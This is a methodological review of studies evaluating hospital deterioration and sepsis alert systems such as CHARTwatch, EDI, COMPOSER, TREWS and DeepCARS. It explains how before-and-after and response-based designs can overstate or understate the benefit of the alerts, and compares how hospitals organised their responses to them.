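The Mount Sinai study counts more escalations of care as evidence that its alerts worked, while the Stanford study counts fewer as the benefit. Both can be right, because an escalation can mean either that staff responded to a patient's decline in time or that they failed to prevent it. The number of escalations is therefore a poor measure of benefit unless researchers also report how patients fared.

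The 2024 evaluation of CHARTwatch, the score whose retraining Colacci and colleagues studied, compared death rates before and after the system was introduced, both on wards that used it and on wards that did not. On the general medical wards in Toronto that used it, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions (adjusted relative risk 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 1.00). On other medical wards, which did not use it, the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. The drop was larger on the wards with CHARTwatch, but the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

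Besides producing a score, the programme sent alerts to doctors, regular emails to nurses and a daily list to the palliative care team. It also included a care pathway that set out how staff should monitor and assess high-risk patients.

### RWJBarnabas before and after

The simplest study design compares patients' outcomes at the same hospitals before and after alerts begin. Its results are also the easiest to misread, because anything else that changed over that period can look like an effect of the alerts.

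Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study in *NEJM AI* of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. After the hospitals introduced alerts based on the EDI, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

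Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that patients with an EDI score above 60 counted as high-risk. The alert went straight to the rapid response team's phones unless the patient was already getting intensive or comfort care, or had recently triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert.

The crude figures amount to a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the reduction was 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Part of the crude improvement therefore came from treating patients who were already less likely to die. The adjusted reduction would lower the original death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, instead of 18.6%.

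Selecting patients by their score could account for some of the rest. Suppose that before the programme, 1,000 patients have scores that pass 60, and 231 of them die. After training, nurses take vital signs more often and record brief abnormalities they would once have missed. As a result, another 330 patients pass 60, of whom only 5% die. The death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, although nobody's outcome has changed. Adjustment would correct this only if the other data showed how much less ill the extra patients were.

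The bias could also make the study underestimate the benefit. If staff treat patients sooner and keep some of them below the threshold of 60, those who still pass it will be sicker on average. Deaths among all ward patients would be a useful check because they don't depend on who reaches the threshold.

Training may also have helped patients directly, since a nurse who has just learned the signs of deterioration may call for help before any alert. The hospitals piloted and adjusted the system for years, and deaths may have been falling anyway. The researchers credit the combination of training, awareness, alerts and automatic calls, and one of them says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Pennic, however, writes that the study proved the value of the alerts.

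### Before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, evaluates Epic's sepsis model using a method meant to improve on a plain before-and-after comparison. The researchers trained models on hospital stays from the 14 months before clinicians could see the score, then used them to predict outcomes without the score for the following four months. Patients died in 1.21% of encounters, compared with a predicted 1.82%.

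The result implies that a sepsis alert prevented a third of all inpatient deaths, including deaths unrelated to sepsis, which is hard to believe. The number of encounters also fell from about 195 a day to 111, which suggests that the hospital's patients, or the way the researchers selected them, had changed. The later period ran from late August to late December and missed most of the winter. If the patients were different, a model trained on the earlier ones could easily overestimate deaths among the later ones.

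The evaluation of COMPOSER, the sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego, found a more plausible effect. Among 6,217 emergency patients with sepsis, mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected after nurses began to see the alerts, a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments rose by 5 percentage points, which may explain the improvement. But the period with alerts lasted only about five months, and the university had no similar departments without alerts for comparison.

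### Answered and unanswered alerts

The least reliable designs compare patients whose alerts got a response with patients whose alerts didn't. The main study of TREWS, a sepsis alert used at five hospitals, covered 6,877 patients whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment than when nobody did. However, clinicians may respond faster to patients with typical, treatable sepsis than to patients with several illnesses that make the diagnosis unclear. Patients with unclear diagnoses may be more likely to die whatever the staff do.

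*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, an earlier trial of DeepCARS, has the same weakness. A second weakness is that it grouped patients by how staff responded to alerts. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 patients within 24 hours of an alert, and the others formed the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated and 2.07% of the usual care group.

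A patient whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert, before anyone could respond, would probably fall into the second group. That group had only about 31 arrests. If eight of them came too soon for a response, excluding them would lower the group's rate to about 1.5% and halve the apparent benefit.

### What happened after the alert

The systems differed at least as much in their response as in their scores.

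| System | Who saw the alert first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Every nurse and doctor on the patient's team | No required response |
| DeepCARS in three hospitals | Bedside nurses and responsible doctors | No required response |
| EDI at Stanford | The patient's nurses and doctors | A shared routine |
| Mount Sinai | The patient's nurses and doctors, or intensive care doctors | An assessment of the patient |
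| EDI at RWJBarnabas | The rapid response team, by phone | A bedside assessment |
| Kaiser Permanente | Nurses working remotely | A chart review, then a bedside assessment and a call to the patient's doctor |

Kaiser's response was the most elaborate. Ward staff never saw the scores. A remote nurse read the chart and, if necessary, contacted a rapid response nurse. One was always on duty, with no patients of their own. That nurse assessed the patient and called the doctor, who could start emergency treatment, arrange a transfer or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checked that staff had followed the procedure. Because the score predicted deterioration up to 12 hours ahead, staff didn't have to rush to the bedside. At RWJBarnabas, by contrast, the alert went to the phones of people who could act at once.

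A hospital with a less accurate score can prevent more deteriorations if its staff respond more effectively to alerts. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. The first hospital's score finds 30 of them, and its staff prevent a third of those deteriorations, or ten. The second hospital's score finds 40, but its staff prevent only a tenth, or four. This is one possible reason deaths were lower with the EDI at RWJBarnabas even though it ranked patients less well than NEWS when Edelson and colleagues compared them.

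Kaiser's score was also far from perfect, with a sensitivity of 49% at its alert threshold. Only about 28% of the patients who died within 30 days of admission had ever reached that threshold, so a 16% reduction in deaths among patients with alerts amounts to a reduction of 4% to 5% among all ward patients. The alerts still helped the patients they identified. False alerts did less harm than they might have because the remote nurses dealt with many of them before they reached the ward.

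A system without machine learning had a similar result. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas in a British hospital before and after monitors began to send abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). This was a small before-and-after study, but it suggests that alerting the right people may matter more than a sophisticated forecast. By contrast, frontline nurses largely ignored Duke's unsuccessful NEWS alerts.

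The response to alerts can't explain all the differences in results, though. Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid response team and saw no fall in deaths, while CONCERN reported one of the largest reductions without adding staff or rules. CONCERN may have worked by telling doctors something they didn't know, that a nurse was worried. A nurse who sees a red icon can also point to it when asking a reluctant doctor to come. The trial didn't test either explanation directly.

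Even Kaiser's researchers could not identify which step reduced deaths. Vital-sign checks, treatments and changes in care directives were much the same with and without the system, although fewer patients died without a palliative care referral when it was in use. The researchers concede that a broader change in the hospitals' culture might explain the improvement. A hospital group could separate the effect of the score from that of the response by giving every ward the same team and randomly choosing whether the team uses NEWS or a more complex model to select patients to visit, but none of these studies did so.
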